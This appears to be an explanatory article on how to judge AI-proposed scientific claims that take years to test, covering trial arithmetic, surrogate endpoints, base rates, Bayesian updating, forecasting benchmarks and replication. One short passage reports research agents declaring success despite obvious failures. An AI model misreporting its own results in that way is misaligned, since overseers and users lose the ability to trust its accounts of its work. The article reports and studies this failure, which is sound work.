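# Verifying AI-generated scientific claims that take a decade to test

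## Why some scientific claims take a decade to check

AI systems now propose mathematical proofs, drug targets, ways to slow ageing and new materials, often faster than anyone can test them. Software can check a proof within hours, but a claim that a drug makes people live longer, or that a material will last thirty years, may take a decade or more to test. In the meantime, investors, doctors and regulators have to decide what to do about the claim.

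A proof is quick to check because everything needed to check it is in the proof itself. A mathematician or an AI system can write it in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program can then check each step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes mathematics and computer science as exceptions within science for this reason.

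Reading alone can't settle a claim such as "this compound cuts the death rate of people in their sixties by 15%". Somebody has to give the compound to thousands of people, withhold it from thousands of others, and count the deaths in each group. Even then, the result has a margin of error. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A trial usually only makes a claim more or less likely to be true, whereas a Lean check settles whether a proof is valid.

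### The vocabulary of a trial

The standard way to test a treatment is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets a placebo or the usual care, so that apart from luck the two groups differ only in the treatment. Without randomisation, the comparison can easily mislead. People who choose to take a supplement, for example, may be richer and healthier than people who don't, and would have lived longer anyway. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to the idea that an AI system could mine old health records instead of running a trial. Those records show what went together under past conditions, which did not include the new drug.

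Researchers often express the result as a hazard ratio (HR). The hazard is the death rate among people still alive, and the HR is the treated group's hazard divided by the control group's. An HR of 0.85 means a 15% lower death rate, but the absolute benefit can be small. If 1.5% of the control group die each year, a 15% reduction saves about two people per thousand per year.

Death is a clinical endpoint, an outcome that matters in itself: how a person feels, how they function or how long they survive. A biomarker is a measured biological characteristic, such as the level of a blood protein or the density of a bone. The official US glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), states that a biomarker does not measure how anyone feels, functions or survives. Trials sometimes use a biomarker in place of the clinical endpoint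 because researchers can measure it sooner. The biomarker is then called a surrogate endpoint, or surrogate. In osteoporosis, the clinical endpoint is a fracture and the surrogate is bone density, which patients cannot notice themselves.

### Rare events, latency and durability

A trial that counts deaths can be slow because deaths are rare, so researchers need many people or many years. It can also be slow because of latency, when the effect appears fifteen years after the cause, as with smoking and lung cancer. Some claims are about durability itself, such as the claim that a vaccine protects for life. A more effective drug helps only when the delay comes from rare events.

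How far it helps follows from a short calculation known as Schoenfeld's formula. Suppose equal numbers of people get the drug and the placebo. After D deaths in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√D. A logarithm of zero means no effect, so for the trial to give a clear result the true value has to lie far enough from zero, and "far enough" means z₁ + z₂ standard errors. Setting |ln HR| equal to (z₁ + z₂) × 2/√D and solving for D gives:

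deaths needed = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

The first constant, z₁ = 1.96, limits false alarms, so that a drug with no effect will produce a "significant" difference only 5% of the time. The second, z₂ = 0.84, sets the power at 80%, meaning the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The top line is then about 31.4. For a 15% cut in mortality, ln 0.85 is −0.1625, which squares to 0.0264, so the trial needs about 1,190 deaths. For a heart failure example with a hazard ratio of about 0.85, *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* (Orué, Dinart and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of 1,156 events, or 1,548 for 90% power.

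Deaths then have to come from people. At 1.5% mortality a year, about 7.2% of the control group die within five years, against 6.2% of the treated group. Getting to 1,190 deaths therefore takes some 18,000 people. Other effect sizes, under the same assumptions, come out like this:

| Cut in mortality | Deaths needed | People followed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11,900 | 169,000 |
| 15% | 1,190 | 18,000 |
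| 25% | 380 | 6,000 |
| 50% | 66 | 1,200 |

### Would better drugs make trials fast?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes an argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that rests on this arithmetic. He grants that bureaucracy slows trials down, but attributes much of the slowness to drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". Drugs that work really well get through much faster, he argues, citing the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. On this view, much of the delay goes away if AI produces more effective drugs.

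The argument is right for rare events, and the table shows how large the difference is. If the 18,000-person trial tested a drug that halved mortality from the first day, about 200 people a year would die across the two groups, and the 66th death would come after roughly four months. Recruiting the volunteers and watching for side effects would take longer.

In an interview, Amodei guessed that clinical trials might come down to one year. Teslo is unconvinced, and argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he conflates the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Late-stage osteoporosis trials, for example, succeed 83.7% of the time, against an average of about 58%, thanks to an unusually good rat model. They still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are infrequent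 and a new drug has to improve on the care patients already get.

The formula supports Teslo's point, because it doesn't include the probability that the drug works. If an AI system got better at picking drugs that work, but those drugs didn't work any better, the final trial would take about as long as it does now. But Amodei's original claim was about the size of the effect, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) Amodei again says that larger effects allow smaller and cheaper trials. That holds for osteoporosis too. A drug that halved fractures compared with the best existing treatment would need a far smaller trial, though whether AI can find such a drug is a separate question.

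The argument fails when a disease takes years to develop. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, is a good test case because it is highly effective. According to *HPV and cervical cancer*, it was 98% effective against precancerous lesions in the FUTURE II trial among women who were free of the relevant virus types at the start and took every dose. *Extended follow-up of invasive cervical cancer risk after quadrivalent HPV vaccination* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish registers to follow 926,362 women for up to 18 years, and found 79% less cervical cancer among those vaccinated before age 17. By the formula, a trial of an effect that large, a hazard ratio of 0.21, needs about 13 cancers.

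Thirteen is a tiny number, and a trial would still have had to wait many years for them. The cancer can appear decades after the infection. *Efficacy of Vaccination against HPV Infections to Prevent Cervical Cancer in France* models what this does to a whole country: about 7% fewer cases of the cancers the vaccine targets ten years after vaccination begins, and 83% fewer after fifty. (Part of that lag is just the time it takes for vaccinated girls to grow up.)

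The delay shows most clearly in the Swedish women who got the vaccine at 17 or older. Their cancer rate was 0.84 times that of unvaccinated women four to six years after the injection and 0.77 times after seven to nine years, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no effect. The ratio then fell to 0.54 in years 10 to 12 and 0.23 in years 13 to 15. Anyone who had looked only at the first nine years could have concluded that the vaccine hardly worked. Many of these women probably already carried the virus, and the vaccine does nothing against an existing infection, so it could not have prevented the early cancers. This was a register study, not a randomised trial, so the women who chose vaccination may also have differed in other ways, though Wu and colleagues adjusted for income, education and the mother's medical history.

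Neither a stronger drug nor a bigger trial gets around this. Suppose a treatment halves mortality, but only from the sixth year on. Over five years of follow-up, the hazard ratio is exactly 1, even with a million participants. Over six years, it averages about 0.92, and detecting the effect takes roughly 4,100 deaths, compared with 66 if the treatment halved mortality from the start. The 4,100 figure is rough because the formula assumes a constant hazard ratio, as Orué and colleagues point out. COVID vaccines avoided this problem because illness follows infection within days and the virus was widespread.

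A surrogate endpoint shortened the wait for the HPV vaccine. According to *Updates on HPV Vaccination*, a World Health Organization meeting in 2003 ruled out cervical cancer as the trial endpoint because waiting for cancers to develop would take too long and because doctors would be ethically obliged to treat any precancerous lesion they found during the trial. The meeting chose lesions and infections as the endpoints instead. Sweden approved the vaccine in late 2006, long before anyone could show an effect on cancer itself, and later cancer data confirmed that the decision was right. Some other surrogates have worked less well, and statisticians have formal tests for deciding which ones to trust.

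Amodei more or less concedes the exception. In the 2024 essay, he notes that ageing "plays out over decades" and guesses that the most important missing piece is a biomarker of ageing that stays reliable even when people optimise for it. The 2026 essay calls surrogate endpoints particularly important in ageing and neurodegeneration. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, since both Amodei and Teslo want better surrogates for slow diseases. Teslo adds that the main obstacle is institutional, because trial data is scattered across companies and there is little reward for pooling it.

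Claims about durability are even harder to check, because the waiting time is part of the claim. Wu and colleagues found that protection in women vaccinated before age 17 was still strong after 13 to 15 years, with a rate ratio of 0.23, but they had too few cases to judge years 16 to 18. A claim of thirty years of protection may well be right, but nobody has observed it. The same is true of a claim that a new roof coating or turbine alloy will last thirty years, and the size of the improvement hardly changes the wait. Engineers can make the material fail sooner by heating or stressing it, but then they have to argue that it fails the same way in the test as it would in normal use.

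### What AI systems propose, and the queue behind them

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the cost of producing another hypothesis to approach zero, while the cost of physical testing stays about the same unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. Computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but laboratories then have to make and measure the interesting ones. The researchers describe an AI-designed drug molecule as a starting point for staged trials that can take a decade. A few such drugs have reached patients, including rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring.

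Co-Scientist is a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. The biologists Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg asked it for genetic factors that might push cells out of senescence, a damaged state linked to ageing. According to Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging*, the system went through tens of thousands of papers and proposed more than 20 new candidates, and laboratory tests confirmed "a couple" of them, with the cells moving into a younger state and functioning better. Co-Scientist also cut the analysis of a large genetic screen from as much as six months to a few days.

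That result is real but limited. Google DeepMind doesn't name the genes, give effect sizes or say how many of the 20 the laboratory tested, so nobody can calculate a hit rate. A younger-looking cell in a dish is also only a biomarker reading. Showing that people live longer would take animal studies, safety trials and then a trial with the 18,000 people in the table, or more. Google DeepMind's *Opening new paths in aging research* (2026) describes a second example, in which the biotechnology company Calico used Co-Scientist to form and test a hypothesis about how metabolism regulates a cell's stress response. Calico has not yet published the findings.

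*AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, tried to measure the backlog of untested hypotheses. It combined a survey of 637 scientists with an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of specialised scientific models. As Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% of the scientists said their backlog had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

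These figures deserve some caution. They are self-reports from scientists in the US or the UK, recruited through online panels that may have drawn in unusually keen AI users. Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. This is a large gap, because if the hypotheses are mediocre, the backlog calls mostly for better sorting rather than more laboratories.

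### Justified confidence

Since the decisive result will not come in time, the person judging a claim needs a standard short of proof. That standard is justified confidence, which here means a calibrated probability high enough for a particular commitment. Someone's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the claims prove true, so that about 70% of the claims rated at 70% are true.

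Whether a claim has been verified enough depends as much on what people will do based on it as on how likely it is to be true. A 5% chance of being right can justify a cheap experiment on cells, and Abudayyeh and Gootenberg could treat a list of 20 candidates in roughly this way. The same 5% would be a poor reason to spend $1 billion on a late-stage trial, and a worse one to give a drug to millions of healthy people for the rest of their lives.

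Calibration is the difficult part. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, which is partly why biologists value the system. *Conjecture Machines* concedes that nobody has yet managed the same for open-ended scientific reasoning. Calibration is even harder in slow fields, because checking whether claims made with 70% confidence prove right 70% of the time requires many claims whose outcomes are known. Claims that resolve in 2036 have no known outcomes yet, so the track record has to come from questions with quicker answers, and it may not carry over to slower ones.

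## Stating the claim and setting a starting probability

The first step is to state which results would show that the claim is wrong. Without that, nobody can put a probability on a claim like "compound X slows ageing", because almost any result is compatible with it. If people who take X die at the usual rate, the claim's supporters can point to better sleep or a younger-looking blood test, or say that the dose was too low.

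Suppose an AI system reads the literature, notices that a hypothetical compound X lengthened the lives of mice in one laboratory, and proposes that people who take X from age 60 will have 15% lower mortality over ten years.

### From a proposal to a testable claim

| Element | Loose version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Older adults | People aged 60 to 64 when they start |
| Dose | Compound X | 50 mg by mouth every day |
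| Comparator | None given | A placebo, with usual care in both groups |
| Outcome | Healthier ageing | Death from any cause |
| Size of effect | Substantial | A 15% lower death rate (hazard ratio 0.85) |
| Time horizon | Long-term | Ten years from the first tablet |

The outcome matters most. Many proposals about ageing promise a longer "healthspan", roughly the years a person spends in good health. Sherry Zhang of the Buck Institute, an ageing research centre, says in The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap* that clinicians, policymakers and biohackers all define the word differently. Death is a cruder measure, but people rarely disagree about its definition. Counting deaths from any cause also avoids crediting a drug that prevents fatal heart attacks but causes as many fatal cancers.

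At the 1.5% yearly mortality assumed earlier, about 139 of every 1,000 people on placebo would die within ten years, against 120 on compound X. A ten-year trial would still need 1,190 deaths, but it could get them from about 9,200 people instead of 18,000. If the trial found exactly a 15% reduction, the 95% confidence interval would still be wide, from about 5% to 24%. A reasonable rule is therefore to count the claim as true if the real reduction is 10% or more, and to accept some doubt near that threshold.

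Even professional researchers often write plans that are too vague to check. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI models write 14,103 forecasting questions from the registered plans behind 39 economics papers. Only 5,307 matched a number in the finished papers, and 1,459 were left after further checks. Some questions were lost because researchers never reported an outcome they had planned to measure. But Vivalt also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer.

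A ten-year claim also needs predictions that come due sooner. For compound X, they might be:

- By the end of 2027, 50 mg a day at least halves the activity of X's target protein in volunteers' blood cells.
- By the end of 2028, mice given X in three new laboratories live at least 10% longer than untreated mice.
- By the end of 2031, a trial of 2,000 people finds no excess of serious infections or hospital admissions in the X group.

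Whoever makes the claim should write down its predictions before the data arrive, along with how likely each one is if the claim is true and if it is false. "Users will report having more energy" is a poor choice because people taking a placebo often report that too. The mouse prediction is better because its failure would count against the claim.

### Choosing a reference class

The starting probability should come from how often similar claims, known as the reference class, have proved right. Drug development offers several reference classes. Phase I trials check safety in a few dozen people, Phase II trials look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred, and Phase III trials test for benefit in hundreds or thousands.

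*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, from the trade association BIO (2021), counted how many drugs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) did the same for molecules from AI-based discovery, with data up to 2023. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen et al., 2024) followed 367 therapies from animal studies onwards.

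| Starting point | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug in Phase I | Moves to Phase II | 52% |
| Drug in Phase II | Moves to Phase III | 29% |
| Drug in Phase III | Company applies for approval | 58% |
| Drug entering Phase I | Regulators eventually approve it | 8% |
| AI-discovered drug in Phase I | Trial succeeds | 21 of 24 |
| AI-discovered drug in Phase II | Trial succeeds | 4 of 10 |
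| Therapy tested in animals | Reaches any human study | 50% |
| Therapy tested in animals | Regulators approve it | 5% |

AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase I, which suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that people tolerate. Their Phase II results are very weak evidence, because ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz called the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz and colleagues modelled equal improvements at different points in drug development and found that better odds of clinical success, especially around Phase II, would help most. Much of the AI work, however, is on earlier steps, where data are plentiful.

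Small changes in what counts as success can change a base rate a lot. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, looked at 675 Phase 3 cancer trials, of which 75% ran to completion. Leaving out trials that stopped for reasons such as funding or slow recruitment raises the figure to 88%. Counting only stops for lack of efficacy as failures raises it to 94%.

The closest match for compound X in the table is the last row, at 5%, but approval is easier to achieve than the result claimed for X. Most approved drugs treat a particular disease and have never been shown to reduce deaths from all causes in people who were well when they started. Drugs that lengthen the lives of generally healthy people would be a better comparison, but too few have been tested to give a rate. A reasonable compromise is to start at 5% and cut it by somewhat more than half, to 2%. The size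 of that cut is a judgement, and somebody else could defend a starting probability of 0.5% or 4%.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 2% is 0.02/0.98, or odds of 1 to 49. The rule is then a single multiplication:

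odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a second AI system is known to approve 60% of the claims that turn out true and 12% of those that turn out false, and it approves the claim about compound X. The likelihood ratio is 60/12 = 5, so the starting odds of 1 to 49 become 5 to 49, and the probability is 5/54, or 9.3%. If the system had rejected the claim, the ratio would have been 40/88, or 0.45, and the probability would have dropped to 0.9%.

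Approval by a fairly discerning judge raises the probability only to 9.3% because most claims like this one are false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 20 are true, and the system approves 12 of them. It also approves about 118 of the 980 false ones, so only 12 of its 130 approvals are right. Raising the claim about compound X from 2% to an even chance takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 49, and a later section gives the full calculation.

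The 2% already accounts for the original mouse experiment, so multiplying by a factor for that experiment would count the same evidence twice. If the second AI system approved X mainly because of that experiment, its approval should also get a factor of less than 5.

### Testing a model on the past

The 60% and 12% in this example are made up. Real figures have to come from the AI system's track record, and the quickest way to build one is a hindcast, in which a model predicts results that are already known but absent from its training data. A language model's training data contains little or no text from after a date called the training cutoff, so in principle any result published later can be used.

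Fezzi shows how badly this can go wrong. It tested how well four models could predict, from a trial's design, whether the trial would run to completion. Completion is not the same as success, since lack of efficacy was cited for only 16% of the stopped trials in the wider dataset. Fezzi scored the models by AUC, here the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen completed trial than to a randomly chosen stopped one. Claude Opus 5.5 got 0.92, where random guessing would get 0.5.

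Part of that came from a leak in the input. When a trial stops, the public registry replaces its planned enrolment with the number of patients who had joined by then, so a figure that looks like part of the design can reveal the outcome. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment was typically 1.02 for completed trials and 0.47 for stopped ones. That ratio alone, with no AI, scored 0.755.

The models had also memorised many of the trials. Fezzi removed each trial's name, number and enrolment and asked the models to identify the trial. Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, and the other three models did so for 43% to 63%. In another test the models saw only a trial's number and title, not its design, and did almost as well as with the full record.

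Fezzi then tested the models on 136 trials whose final status appeared only after GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025. Without the enrolment figure, Claude's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.72 and GPT-5.5's from 0.84 to 0.65. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The scores may have fallen partly because the new trials were harder. Claude's own cutoff is June 2026, so it could have seen some of these outcomes. But it barely outperformed GPT-5.5 on the trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen, and led by a wide margin on the 43 whose outcomes neither could have seen. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain Claude's lead, although only nine of those 43 trials had stopped.

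An AUC can be turned into a rough likelihood ratio if the scores of completed and stopped trials follow bell curves of equal width, and a score above the midpoint between them counts as a "yes". An AUC of 0.90 then gives a ratio of about 4.5, and 0.72 gives about 2. If the model predicted as well for compound X, which is far from certain, a "yes" would raise the 2% to about 8% with an AUC of 0.90 and about 4% with 0.72.

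*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work showing that telling a current model to ignore everything it learned after some date fails to reproduce real ignorance. The thorough solution is to train a new model only on text from before that date. In a famous version of this idea, reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggests training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He calls this a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports the same proposal and Hassabis's forecast that AGI will arrive in two to three years.

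Passing this test would be an extraordinary feat, but it would be little help in deciding how far to trust the system's next proposal. The test covers only general relativity, which was chosen because it turned out to be right, and a system that produced it along with 500 wrong theories would also pass. For verification, it would be more useful to ask the 1911 model for probabilities on a long list of ideas from the period, including the ones that failed.

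Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931 and filtered out documents with signs of later origin. The model still contained some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents, modern introductions to old books, and AI transcription tools, which sometimes insert them into old pages. A single stray footnote about Einstein might spoil the result of Hassabis's test.

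### Forecasts sealed in advance

Predicting results that don't exist yet avoids most of this. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public contest for forecasting drug trials. Entrants submit predictions before a three-month window opens. When it closes, the organisers score predictions only for trials whose first results of any kind came out during the window. Most questions ask whether the treatment group did significantly better than the control group on a named outcome, much like the claim about compound X.

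To establish that no result was public beforehand, the researchers used several search systems and manually checked 50 trials, taking two to four hours on each. Of these, 49 passed, and the researchers excluded the other after finding a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster.

The first live contest took entries until the end of May 2026. Before that, Wang and colleagues built two practice sets from trials that reported in 2025 and tested that year's models on them. On the later set, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each got about 74% on the treatment-versus-control questions, where guessing gets 50%. A small neural network trained on basic facts about each trial got 68%. The small network did better at predicting whether a trial would meet its stated goal, with 68% compared to 58% for GPT-5 and Claude. If a model is equally good at spotting successes and failures, 74% accuracy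 means a likelihood ratio of 74/26, or about 2.8.

Results in other fields are very different. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were, so a user couldn't rely on their confidence to pick out the correct answers.

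Vivalt's results for economics are much more favourable. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, after its cutoff, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ on an outcome.) Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' 80% ranges contained the true result about 80% of the time and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

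Better models explain only part of the difference. GPT-5.1, which is about as old as the models in *SciPredict*, had an average squared error of 0.030 on the same economics questions and beat both simple rules. The kind of question probably matters more. Economic treatments mostly have small effects, so a cautious guess is usually close, while a chemistry question can have an answer that nobody would guess.

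Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In Fezzi's main set, giving every trial the same 75% chance of completion scores 0.185. Claude scored 0.101. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the constant 75% forecast. Its score improved to 0.148 after Fezzi adjusted its probabilities to fit known outcomes.

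That adjustment needs known outcomes, which slow claims don't have. Rare successes are also a problem. When Fezzi counted only stops for lack of efficacy as failures, 94% of trials fell on one side, and none of the four models beat a constant forecast until after adjustment. Outcomes for claims like the one about compound X are just as lopsided. If 2% are true, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores an excellent 0.02 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. It would take about 500 claims to find even ten true ones to test a model on.

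### From fast questions to slow ones

Nearly all these records come from questions that resolve within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a projection that language models will match the best human forecasters around the end of 2026 on a benchmark that includes politics and finance. It adds that it is still unclear whether the models' calibration extends to vaguer, long-range questions.

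Skill at forecasting short trials may partly carry over to long ones, because knowing why earlier drugs failed and starting from a base rate help with both. But Shaywitz points out that AI does best where feedback is fast, cheap and trustworthy, and claims that take years to test offer none of that. Some of the skill may also be irrelevant to these claims. A model can predict that a cancer trial will stop by spotting that its sponsor is short of money, but that doesn't help it judge whether compound X prevents deaths in year eight.

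Trials that began long ago and are about to report could show whether skill at forecasting short trials carries over to long ones. If a trial enrolled people in 2017 and publishes in 2027, a forecaster who seals a prediction today waits only a year for the result. Contests like CT Open could score such trials separately. If a model did as well on ten-year trials as on one-year trials, that would be good evidence of carry-over, especially if it could also tell which effects appear late, as with the HPV vaccine. But few ten-year trials report in any one year, so the scores would be imprecise. Even with 136 trials, the 95% interval around Claude's AUC of 0.72 ran from 0.64 to 0.80.

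Models trained only on old text offer another way to test long-range forecasts, because the outcomes are already known. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to their pre-1931 model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The team plans to measure how forecasting gets worse at longer range. A medical version could train a model on text up to 1990 and ask it to predict the results of trials that reported in 2000 and in 2010. These models are still weak, so a poor score might reflect limited ability more than the distance of the forecast.

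### How readily AI systems reject an idea

An AI system's approval is useful evidence only if the system often withholds it. If the system approves 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and its approval raises the probability that the claim about compound X is true from 2% to 2.1%.

The largest study of this so far suggests that 2025's models were not far from that. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge AI-generated hypotheses about their own research. The researchers extracted the scientific puzzle from each preprint, removed the original hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose new ones. Each participant then rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue.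 The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

The models almost never proposed that an expected effect was absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed no effect, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, since journals publish few negative results. A model asked for possible explanations of the mouse data may therefore never list "X does nothing".

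Bao and colleagues also asked three AI systems to rate hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly. The AI systems put nearly everything in the upper middle, and no system's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the measures. Encouraging the systems to use extreme scores made little difference. They also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.3 to 6.2 in the case of DeepSeek R1. (The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't show which side had the better ideas.)

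The ratings are opinions, and nobody yet knows which of the hypotheses are true. The scientists also knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and more senior scientists were less willing to pursue them, regardless of the ratings they gave. The AI judges were 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, so newer systems may well be stricter. The leniency also seems to come partly from training. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings, and in biology it agreed with the scientists 67% of the time on which of two hypotheses was more probable, compared with 55% for the best off-the-shelf model trained to predict human preferences.

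AI systems can also overrate their own work. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents attempt four machine-learning research projects from start to finish. Three failed, and one recurring problem was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures.

Anyone who plans to rely on an AI judge can first measure its leniency by mixing the claim of interest with a few dozen similar claims that failed after the model's training cutoff, all unlabeled, and counting how many the model approves. If it approves the claim of interest and nine in ten of the failed ones, its approval is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

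## Re-analysis and independent replication

The claim about compound X started with a mouse experiment in one laboratory. Somebody should check that the result is real before anyone asks what it means for people. The quickest check takes an afternoon and the most thorough takes years, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and stop if the result fails.

| Check | Errors it can catch | What the checker needs |
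|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on the same data | Bugs, copying errors, numbers nobody can regenerate | The data, the code and its settings |
| Re-analyse the raw data | A result that depends on one choice of method, or a misread measurement | Unprocessed data and a log of every analysis tried |
| Repeat the experiment in the same laboratory | Luck, and one-off mistakes such as a mislabelled cage | A protocol fixed in advance |
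| Repeat it elsewhere | Local conditions, and steps nobody wrote down | The same materials and a full protocol |
| Use another organism or method | An effect peculiar to one mouse strain or one instrument | A prediction of what the new test should show |

Repeating a published analysis often fails to produce the same result. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, checked social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers repeated the analyses in 143 papers and got the published result precisely in 54% of them and at least approximately in 74%. They got at least approximately the same result 91% of the time when they had both the original data and the code, but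 only 38% of the time when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

SCORE also had at least five analysts independently re-analyse the same data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. Of their analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the analyses produced an effect size within a narrow margin of the published figure.

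The laboratory that tested compound X could rule out luck by repeating the experiment with new mice, but not the influence of its own conditions, such as the feed, the water or how its staff handle the animals. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* describes three experiments on different insects, each run at three sites. The researchers reproduced the overall treatment effect in 83% of the replicate experiments, but the size of the effect in only 66%.

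Repeating the experiment in a different organism is a tougher test. Many laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that only delayed tumours could lengthen their lives a good deal without slowing ageing in general. But if a drug worked in mice and failed in rats, the mouse result could still be correct, because the two species may respond differently.

### What to ask for

An AI system that proposes a scientific claim should supply enough for someone else to check it, and most systems don't. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, mainly in computing. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. (A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices.) Only 38% report any method for checking that a finding is new, although the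 researchers who classified the systems agreed less about this than about which files were released.

The log of analyses matters because an AI agent can run many of them. Suppose X does nothing, and an agent runs 20 independent analyses of the data. The chance that at least one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 analyses, it is above 99%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the true figures are lower, but the problem remains. Rerunning the code for a significant analysis would reproduce its result, and readers could learn about the failed analyses only from the log.

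The AI system read about the compound X experiment but did not perform it, so the checker has to ask the laboratory for a sample of the compound and the birth and death dates of every mouse, including any that the researchers excluded. The AI system should supply its log, including the other compounds it considered. Whoever repeats the experiment should fix the dose, the number of mice, the main analysis and the rules for excluding animals before the first mouse gets the compound.

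Published papers rarely contain everything needed to repeat an experiment. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact cancer papers. The data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan the number of animals or samples were public for four of the 193. The team eventually completed 50 of the experiments.

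### How often results hold up

Those 50 experiments make up the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. Outside experts reviewed each protocol before the work began, which made it hard to adjust the method afterwards to get a preferred answer. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 effects from the replications with the originals. For 97 positive effects with usable numbers, 43% of the replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the originals had been accurate. Another 7% found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

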